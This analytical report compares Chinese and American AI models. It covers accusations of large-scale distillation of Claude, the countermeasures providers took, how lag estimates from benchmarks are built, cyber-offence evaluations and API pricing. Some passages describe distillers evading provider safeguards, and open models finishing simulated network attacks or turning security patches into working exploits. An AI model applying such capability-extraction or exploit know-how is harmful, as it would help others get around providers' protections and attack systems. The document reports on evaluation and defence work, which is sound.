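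On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China in a memo of distilling American models on an industrial scale. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* reports his argument that foreign companies could then undercut American ones with products that seem to perform comparably on selected benchmarks. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot specifically of distilling Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, to improve Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report doesn't support this. It says only one distillation case involved Fable, and the attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu.

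On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" where covert distillation crossed into intellectual-property theft. He published no new evidence with the warning. On 8 September the National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). Reuters reported in the Hindustan Times that the government still hadn't taken punitive action by November.

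The accused companies have said much less about the specific charges than DeepSeek said about the one concerning R1. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). When US Commerce Department officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no commitments. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington is using the issue to align Congress and the executive branch behind a common agenda.

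### Whether distillation explains the small lag

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that the gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. Even then, Chinese developers would be within about a year of the frontier.

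Nobody seems to have measured how much training on a stronger model's outputs improves a model that is already near the frontier. The published experiments use small models, which have far more to learn from a strong one. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, but its report gives no figures for those gains.

The volumes are large enough to matter. Lambert assumed 10,000–25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that the February campaigns yielded 150–400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in a similar training set for Olmo 3. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be 1.5–3.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 5–11% of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. Probably much less than that went into training, because Alibaba also used Claude for engineering work, and other companies had Claude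 grade answers or serve their customers.

But the number of exchanges doesn't closely match how capable the resulting models are. MiniMax had by far the highest count in the February disclosures, yet its M4 is clearly behind the frontier. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. An article in Just Security concludes from the disclosures that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". This may be true of the 2026 models, but the disclosures are weak evidence that it is true of V3, whose low training cost roughly fits the long-run trend in algorithmic efficiency.

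Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT when users ask what they are. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert attributes this to training on text that American models wrote, which leaves traces of those models' typical phrases. These answers are good evidence that the developers used such text, but they don't show how much it improved their models. Much of that text is also on the open web.

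Distillation may also make the lag look smaller than it is. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* argues that a student can approach its teacher's benchmark scores without learning to recover from mistakes, and that investors mostly see the benchmarks. This would fit the pattern of models that test well but disappoint on long tasks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, points to an exception in penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system), where Z.ai's GLM 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6.

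British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading US models at exploiting software flaws, despite its strong general scores. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so those skills would have been mostly missing from the training data.

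Zhipu's experience gives this some support. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to distil Fable's cyber skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. However, Anthropic also says a distilled model can gain dangerous cyber abilities from exchanges that contain little about the subject, because general reasoning carries over. The explanation may also be unnecessary, since The Decoder says K3's results fit an earlier estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

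ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may provide a better test of how much distillation matters. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, has barred its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. A Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation could at best help ByteDance keep closing the gap and would hardly let it pull ahead. If ByteDance's models keep pace with those of its Chinese rivals under this rule, distillation probably matters less than Washington believes.

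### Countermeasures

American companies have made distillation harder. Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that behave alike, asks suspicious users to verify their identity and bans those who fail. It also shares technical information with other developers and cloud providers. Claude now shows users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and Anthropic charges for requests even when Claude detects distillation and refuses to answer. Google had already hidden the reasoning of its Gemini models, probably also to prevent distillation.

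Hiding a model's reasoning makes distillation less effective but doesn't prevent it. In *The Distillation Game*, student models trained on summaries of the reasoning learned less than those trained on the full reasoning, but they still improved noticeably. Lambert doubts that any company can stop distillation completely while it sells access to its best models, and thinks restricting chip sales would have a far greater effect.

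Anthropic says its new measures have so far cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it concedes the effect may not last. The Economist puts the cost at perhaps 5–7% of Anthropic's revenue. A company is unlikely to give up that much unless it believes distillation helps its competitors, but we can't infer from the loss how much it helps them.

There are early signs that the change is affecting followers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a report that DeepSeek is struggling with the loss of access to American models' reasoning, and suggests that the lag could grow to nine months. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation was behind their progress. In November, Washington also tightened the rules on renting chips abroad, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips.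 In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist, called the two pressures together a short-term "total lockdown". Because the two pressures came so close together, a longer lag in 2027 wouldn't by itself show which had caused it.

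## How far the cheap models trail the frontier

In April 2026, Stanford University's annual AI Index reported that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". The best American model led by 2.7% (Business Today, 2026). About two weeks later, a US government laboratory estimated that Chinese models were eight months behind. The findings differ mainly because the two organizations used different tests and calculated the gap from the scores in different ways.

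### Turning test scores into months

The eight-month figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests American and foreign models at NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI's method is based on item response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. The method rates students higher for answering hard questions and rates a question harder if only strong students answer it correctly. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

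In its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, CAISI (2026) gave each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. Only the difference between the two matters:

odds of solving the task = 10^((ability − difficulty) ÷ 400)

CAISI estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and each of these five domains counts equally, however many benchmarks it contains. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. An extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten, and an extra 200 points multiplies them by about three.

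OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, a day before V4-Pro came out. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 against V4-Pro's 800, which gives it about 14 times V4-Pro's odds of solving a given task. If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time. If V4-Pro solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 61% of the time. Both scores have a margin of error of 28 points, so if the errors are independent, the true multiplier is probably between 11 and 18. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, scored 999, which gives it about three times V4-Pro's odds.

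A gap of this size looks smaller in a benchmark's overall score because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. If V4-Pro solves each task in the easy half of a test 90% of the time and each task in the hard half 5% of the time, its overall score is 47.5%. GPT-5.5 would solve about 99% of the easy half and 43% of the hard half, for an overall score of 71%.

To express the gap in months, CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date. It fits one straight line through the American models that beat every earlier American model, and another through the Chinese models that beat every earlier Chinese one. The lag is the number of months by which the Chinese line trails the American one, which was roughly eight in May. A direct comparison gives about the same lag, since V4-Pro performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

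### CAISI's results since 2025

CAISI began testing Chinese models in September 2025, when it found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. That November it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model that Moonshot had just released. CAISI (2025) called it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1.

Kimi K2 Thinking nearly matched GPT-5 on exam-style questions, scoring 89.3% against 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. It did much worse on tasks in which the model works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools. It scored 40.0% against GPT-5's 73.5% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and 56.2% against Claude Opus 4's 66.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from public software projects. Opus 4 had come out more than five months before Kimi K2 Thinking, so the lag on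 this kind of work was longer than that.

After the May 2026 evaluation of V4-Pro, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in cyber tasks to Opus 4.6, released a little over four months earlier.

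The July assessment also gives scores for V4-Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful Anthropic model from April. These are percentages, and higher is better:

| Benchmark | V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32 (partly estimated) | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (attacks on known software flaws) | no result | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
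| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 43.8 | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science) | 73.5 | 74.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90.4 | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96.4 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
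| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 95.7 | 97.8 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

The change from eight months to six is weak evidence that the gap narrowed in the spring. CAISI's May evaluation covered five domains, including abstract reasoning, which it tested with visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. V4-Pro scored 46% on them and GPT-5.5 scored 79%, one of the widest gaps in the evaluation. The 15 benchmarks used for the July figure don't include ARC-AGI-2, and dropping it probably made the lag look shorter. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4-Pro.

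### Cyber capabilities

Governments watch cyber skills most closely, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it without the developer's supervision. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has run the most detailed comparison. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates that open models lag by four to seven months, down from the six to ten months the institute had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

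The low end comes from 70 tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The high end comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and the institute estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then.

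UK AISI tests models on fewer simulated networks than separate tasks, so it treats the network results as weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

The finding that Kimi K3 was far behind on cyber skills comes from a joint British and American test in July. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even a completed run shows only that a model can break into small, poorly defended networks.

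K3 trailed the frontier by more on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, and earns credit for each stage of an attack it completes. K3 did not reach the last stage, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models reached it in 20 on average. The Decoder reported overall scores of 32.2% for K3 and 76.2% for the American models.

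The institutes did not give a lag in months for K3. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the estimates for other models.

Models behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reported in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index and six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

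### Public and private tests

In DeepSeek's own results, V4-Pro matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old when it came out. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it less than two months behind. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with the 60% CAISI had measured for Opus 4.6.

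PortBench is a held-out test, meaning CAISI has never published its tasks. Developers can train on a public test's questions, either deliberately or because they have spread across the web. They can also keep adjusting a model until its score on a well-known test rises, without making it much better at anything else.

In *How far behind are open models* (2026), Håvard Tveit Ihle, who runs a private test of machine-learning programming, and his collaborators compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each benchmark, they set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model to pass a threshold and the first open one. Open models were about four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

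Their estimate of the gap on private tests may be somewhat too high. OpenAI has had access to problems in FrontierMath, one of the private mathematics tests, which could have helped closed models pass thresholds early. People who run private tests also often rent open models from outside hosts to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host makes a model perform worse than it should. Ihle and his collaborators suspect the gap is larger still in real work, because developers also train on the kinds of tasks that private tests contain. This is plausible, but they have no data on it.

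Even honest scores can mislead if the developer chooses which ones to publish. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work. None tested long documents, cyber skills or advanced mathematics. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

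### Saturated tests and percentage gaps

The three mathematics tests in CAISI's table no longer separate the models. OTIS AIME has only 30 problems, so V4-Pro's 97.1% is about one problem short of GPT-5.5's perfect score. V4-Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three tests. A comparison that relies on tests like these will make Chinese models appear to have caught up.

A related weakness of leaderboards is that a percentage lead can be almost meaningless. In CAISI's method only the differences between scores matter, so adding 1,000 points to every model's score would leave all the predictions unchanged but cut GPT-5.5's lead over V4-Pro from 58% to 26%. An earlier edition of Stanford's AI Index took its percentage gap from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers and the ratings work in a similar way. If the 2.7% also came from there, and the ratings were around 1,500, the lead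 was about 40 points, and the American model would win about 56% of the votes. This vote share is weak evidence about difficult tasks, since voters mostly ask everyday questions and may not notice which answer is more correct.

In October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea put the Chinese lag at a record low of 3%, down from 9% in May, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The figure comes from LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which Anthropic's best model scored 83.4 and V4.1 Flash scored 81.1. Such a close score from DeepSeek's smaller model suggests that the test doesn't distinguish strong models very well. Chinese companies held only three of the top 15 places.

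### Counting the months

Epoch AI's four-month figure appears to directly contradict CAISI's eight months. Epoch AI (2026) combined many benchmarks into one index, using a method similar to CAISI's, and compared the best open-weight model with the best closed one for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It then looked for the most recent date when the best closed model wasn't significantly better than the open one.

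Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models trail the frontier depends on what counts as "significantly" behind. Epoch AI recalculates its index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and it counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher than the frontier model in at least 5% of these recalculations. A model that is probably still behind can therefore count as level. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six. The six-month figure is the better estimate of how long open models take to match the frontier, which is what most people want to know.

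The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. Open models were 8 points behind on average, with a range of 7 to 11. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

The measured lag also depends on the date of the estimate. A follower is closest to the frontier on the day it releases a model, and the lag then grows by a month each month until a better follower appears. Estimates made at a release therefore tend to show a short lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. GLM-5.2 scored 51, and the leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

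scaling01's calculations for K3 show how much each choice contributes. On Artificial Analysis's index, K3 was about 1.5 months behind at its release, and a comparison of trend lines put the lag at 2.9 months. On a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index, the same two methods gave about five months and six. So using trend lines added roughly a month, and changing the index added three or four. scaling01 prefers Epoch AI's index because it accounts for the difficulty of each test, while agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's.

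Epoch AI's figure also compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The distinction made little difference in spring 2026, because Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 outscored Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max. In earlier years, the best open models were often American, such as Meta's Llama. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

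### Token budgets and unreleased models

CAISI limited agents to one million weighted tokens per task on PortBench and half a million on SWE-bench Verified. Every token the model writes counts in full, each distinct token it reads counts 23%, and each token sent to it, including repeats, counts another 2%. Repeats are common because agents usually resend their whole history at every step. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 400,000 distinct ones and receives 10 million in total has used 492,000 weighted tokens, almost the entire limit on SWE-bench Verified.

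Strict token limits hurt models that need many tokens to finish, as Chinese models sometimes do, so a higher limit could shrink the measured lag. But this doesn't seem to explain UK AISI's results. It normally allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and when it raised the limit to 50 million per task on a larger set of tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models.

All these estimates also depend on release dates, and American companies sometimes use their best models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the true gap because leading companies don't always release their strongest models. Chinese companies could also be holding back their strongest models, which would partly offset this. Still, scaling01 argues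 that American companies test more thoroughly for safety before release, and estimates this could add a month to the lag.

### Objections to CAISI's measurements

CAISI has a conflict of interest in measuring the Chinese lag. It is part of the Commerce Department, which also houses BIS, and a long lag makes BIS's chip rules look successful. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks in advance, not by their results. It has also published findings that favour Chinese developers, including that V4-Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on most tests. Since Epoch AI's stricter figure is also six months, any bias is probably small.

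Outsiders can't check PortBench, one of the tests on which Chinese models do worst. CAISI said in May that it planned to publish a detailed description, but it can't publish the tasks themselves without losing the advantage of a held-out test.

Commenters on Ihle's analysis noted that CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores are lower than the official ones for Opus 4.6 (63% against about 69%) and GPT-5.5 (79% against 85%). CAISI explains that it averages the tasks differently from the test's creators. Both American models scored about six points lower, so CAISI's results can still be compared with each other, but V4-Pro's 46% should not be compared with the official scores.

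CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own rented servers, where a setup error could have lowered their scores. To rule this out, it reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond and GLM-5.2's published results on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test. It also used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests; GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. These checks are reassuring about the servers but give less assurance about agent work, where the gap is widest. CAISI ran every model in the same simple agent program, and a developer might get better results from its own model with a program designed for it. UK AISI acknowledges that its similar setup probably underestimates open models slightly.

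CAISI tested the American models with their companies' external safety filters switched off, to measure the most they could do. The public gets the versions with filters, so the gap in cyber skills between the American models people can use and the Chinese ones they can download is smaller than the results suggest.

A more basic problem is that a single ability score hides differences between subjects. V4-Pro beats Opus 4.6 in mathematics but is far behind it in cyber tasks, so its average of 800 describes neither well. CAISI's formula also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well, whereas Epoch AI estimates this for each benchmark. CAISI says it chose the simpler formula because it is easy to use and predicts results well. But CAISI's margins of error cover only statistical noise in the scores, and a different choice of tests could move a model's score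 by much more than 28 points.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, though people keep describing China as catching up. The evidence on whether the gap is narrowing is mixed. UK AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. Ihle and his collaborators found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. By Epoch AI's generous method, the average lag for open models rose from three months for the period up to October 2025 to four in early 2026.

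Most of the latest estimates put the gap at between six and seven months. In September, Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of partly assembled IKEA furniture. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* (2026) put the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind on dozens of tests. In late November, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, at 47, according to Tom's Hardware. K3 had ranked third in July, but the two results are not directly comparable because Artificial Analysis changed its index in between, adding tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one of how often a model makes things up.

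Most of these figures measure how long ago frontier models were at the followers' current level, so they don't reflect a jump at the frontier until a follower has matched it. UK AISI considers Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen, and warns that its estimate of four to seven months doesn't predict how soon open models will match them. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend on Epoch AI's index and estimated that a Chinese model would reach Mythos Preview's general level around March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a range of nine to 14 months. Based on the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai alone, the central estimate was closer to nine months, or late December 2026.

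## What the models cost to use, and who uses them

A model that trails the frontier by six months can still be the better buy if it does the same work for less money. A customer's cost per solved task depends on the price per token, the number of tokens the model uses and how often it succeeds.

### From token prices to the cost of a solved task

Providers charge separate rates for output, for uncached input, which the model reads for the first time, and for cached input, which the provider has already processed and stored. Cached input costs far less than uncached input. In its May 2026 evaluation, CAISI used list prices for DeepSeek's V4-Pro of $1.74 per million tokens of uncached input, $0.0145 for cached input and $3.48 for output. For GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, the prices were $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50.

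Suppose a coding agent reads 100,000 uncached tokens and 900,000 cached ones, and writes 20,000. The cost is

V4-Pro: 0.1 × $1.74 + 0.9 × $0.0145 + 0.02 × $3.48 ≈ $0.26

GPT-5.4 mini: 0.1 × $0.75 + 0.9 × $0.075 + 0.02 × $4.50 ≈ $0.23

Suppose a model reads a 10,000-token science problem, none of it cached, and writes 100,000 tokens, nearly all of them reasoning. This costs about $0.37 with V4-Pro and about $0.46 with GPT-5.4 mini. So V4-Pro is 10% more expensive on the agent task and 20% cheaper on the reasoning task, even though each model's per-token prices are the same for both tasks.

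The agent result reverses when less than about 8% of the input is uncached, which is often the case for real agents. V4-Pro then becomes the cheaper model. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured coding agents at Moonshot's Kimi K3 prices and found that 90–94% of their tokens were cached input and 3–7% were uncached input. Output was under 4% of the tokens but at least half of the cost. With that mix, V4-Pro would cost 9–25% less than GPT-5.4 mini.

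These calculations assume that both models use the same number of tokens, which they rarely do. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost when models reasoned before answering, so the length of a model's reasoning matters more than most price differences. On the science problem, V4-Pro would lose its advantage if it wrote 27% more than GPT-5.4 mini. In *The Price of Thinking* (2026), Chen and colleagues compared list prices with actual costs on real workloads and found that list prices put the models in the wrong order in about a third of 336 comparisons. The amount of reasoning caused these errors on single questions, and extra steps and longer context also contributed in agent work.

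Price matters more for agents because they use so many tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that an average coding task uses 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat with several turns. Runs that used more tokens didn't succeed more often, partly because the hardest tasks use the most tokens. *OckBench* (2025), a test of reasoning efficiency, also found that models often write at length on problems they fail to solve, and customers pay for those tokens too.

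If a customer retries until the model succeeds, and each attempt is independent, the average cost of a solved task is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. Suppose V4-Pro costs $0.10 per attempt and GPT-5.5 costs $0.50. By CAISI's estimates of ability, GPT-5.5 solves 93% of the tasks that V4-Pro solves half the time, so a solved task costs $0.20 with V4-Pro and $0.54 with GPT-5.5. On harder tasks, which V4-Pro solves 10% of the time and GPT-5.5 61%, a solved task costs $1.00 with V4-Pro and $0.82 with GPT-5.5. In this example, the less capable model is cheaper for routine work, but its advantage shrinks as tasks get harder and eventually reverses.

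Token prices also leave out the staff time needed to catch confident wrong answers. Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* reports that the October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash did badly on a test of whether models decline to answer when they don't know.

### CAISI's comparisons and the choice of rival

In September 2025, CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 to perform at a similar level on 13 benchmarks. The model was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). By May 2026, DeepSeek's V4-Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, costing from 53% less to 41% more depending on the benchmark.

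For the May comparison, CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4-Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. That left only GPT-5.4 mini, which was a reasonable match in ability, with a score of 749 against V4-Pro's 800.

CAISI compares DeepSeek with its toughest American competitor on price. Many customers would be switching from something like GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus, and they would save much more. CAISI's approach is still the right one for judging whether Chinese models are cheap for what they can do, since a comparison with GPT-5.5 would mix up price and ability. But it makes little sense to filter models by token price before measuring the cost of tasks, because the filter removes models that are expensive per token but could be cheap per task if they need few tokens.

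CAISI also counted only the tasks that both models solved, which leaves out money spent on failures, though that matters little for two models of similar ability. It ran V4-Pro on servers it rented but used DeepSeek's list price, so the comparison shows what DeepSeek charged, not what the model costs to run.

On 22 May, three weeks after CAISI published its results, DeepSeek announced that it would make a temporary 75% discount on V4-Pro permanent, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*. All three rates fell to a quarter of CAISI's figures. With the same token counts, V4-Pro would have been cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on all seven benchmarks, by 65–88%.

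### Prices since 2025

*U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a report for the American think tank RAND, gives the most careful published estimate of the overall price gap. It estimates that Chinese models cost one-sixth to one-fourth as much as American ones. The estimate compares list prices for API access (access for other companies' software) in July 2025 and doesn't measure what the developers spend to run their models.

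The ratio also depends heavily on which models are compared. In the price table of the full RAND (2026) report, DeepSeek's R1 costs $2.19 per million output tokens, about a quarter of the $8 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 but only 3% of the $75 for Claude Opus 4. R1 uses output tokens to write out its reasoning and GPT-4.1 doesn't, so even the comparison with GPT-4.1 overstates the saving per task. According to the report, the models may also differ significantly in performance.

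DeepSeek's prices have since changed so much that any fixed ratio soon goes out of date. The table applies these prices, in dollars per million tokens, to the agent and reasoning tasks above, assuming the same token counts throughout.

| Model and date (2026) | Uncached input | Cached input | Output | Agent task | Reasoning task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, May | 0.75 | 0.075 | 4.50 | $0.23 | $0.46 |
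| V4-Pro, April | 1.74 | 0.0145 | 3.48 | $0.26 | $0.37 |
| V4-Pro, late May | 0.44 | 0.0036 | 0.87 | $0.06 | $0.09 |
| V4-Pro, mid-August, peak | 1.32 | 0.044 | 3.96 | $0.25 | $0.41 |
| V4.1 Flash, September, peak | 0.30 | 0.006 | 1.20 | $0.06 | $0.12 |

The May discount set off a price war in China. By the end of June, DeepSeek was planning a surcharge at busy times (Jiang 2026, *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). The August increase was much larger and returned V4-Pro's peak prices to roughly their April level. Global Times' *DeepSeek raises API prices amid push for healthier commercialization* gives the peak hours as 9 am to noon and 2 to 6 pm in Beijing. Those hours fall in the evening or night in the United States, so American companies pay the half-price off-peak rate during their working day.

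The price fell again in September, when DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash and began sending requests for V4-Pro to it, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). The October update did not change token prices, and Exame's *DeepSeek atualiza IA com promessa de respostas mais rápidas* (2026) notes that the promised savings depend on the model using fewer tokens per task. By DeepSeek's own measurement, a coding task costs about $0.20, as Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance* reports.

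American prices have fallen too. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by 80%, and Anthropic launched Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. In August, Luna cost $1.20 per million output tokens, less than the $1.32 that DeepSeek charged for V4 Flash at peak hours, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*. At the top of the range, Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost $15 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30. By early December, their successors, K3.1 Pro and GPT-6.2 Sol, both cost about $10, so Moonshot was no longer cheaper. DeepSeek still charges about an eighth of that for V4.1 Flash at peak hours, though the model is weaker.

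### What makes low prices possible

Efficiency accounts for a good part of DeepSeek's low prices. V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, but only 16 billion are active for each token, a third as many as in V4-Pro. Its cache uses 890 bytes per token, so the cache for a million-token conversation fits in less than a gigabyte. That is a quarter of the HBM that V4 Flash needed, which helps explain how DeepSeek can charge 50 times less for cached input than for uncached. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, notes that the discount matters most for agents, which may reread the same code and instructions many times.

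Margins also explain part of the price gap. The bank UBS estimated in July that Chinese developers often charge 10–20% of foreign prices and still make gross margins of 20–40%, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving requests (TechNode, 2026). If UBS is right, serving costs Chinese developers about 6–16% of what foreign companies charge. American companies must therefore have higher costs, much higher margins or both, and they need those margins to pay for research on a far larger scale.

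Gross margins don't cover the cost of developing the next model, so developers need other funding. RAND thinks most providers in both countries operate at a loss. It says Chinese companies rely extensively on subsidies from the government and state-owned companies for training, computing and electricity, but gives no amounts. Private investment could matter just as much. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, yet CAISI noted that investors valued it at $65 billion in July 2026. DeepSeek cut its prices in May while seeking its first outside funding, at a valuation of about $44 billion, according to Caixin Global (2026). A company seeking investment has a reason to use low prices to gain market share. American developers have done the same, and RAND cites a projected OpenAI loss of $5–8 billion in 2024.

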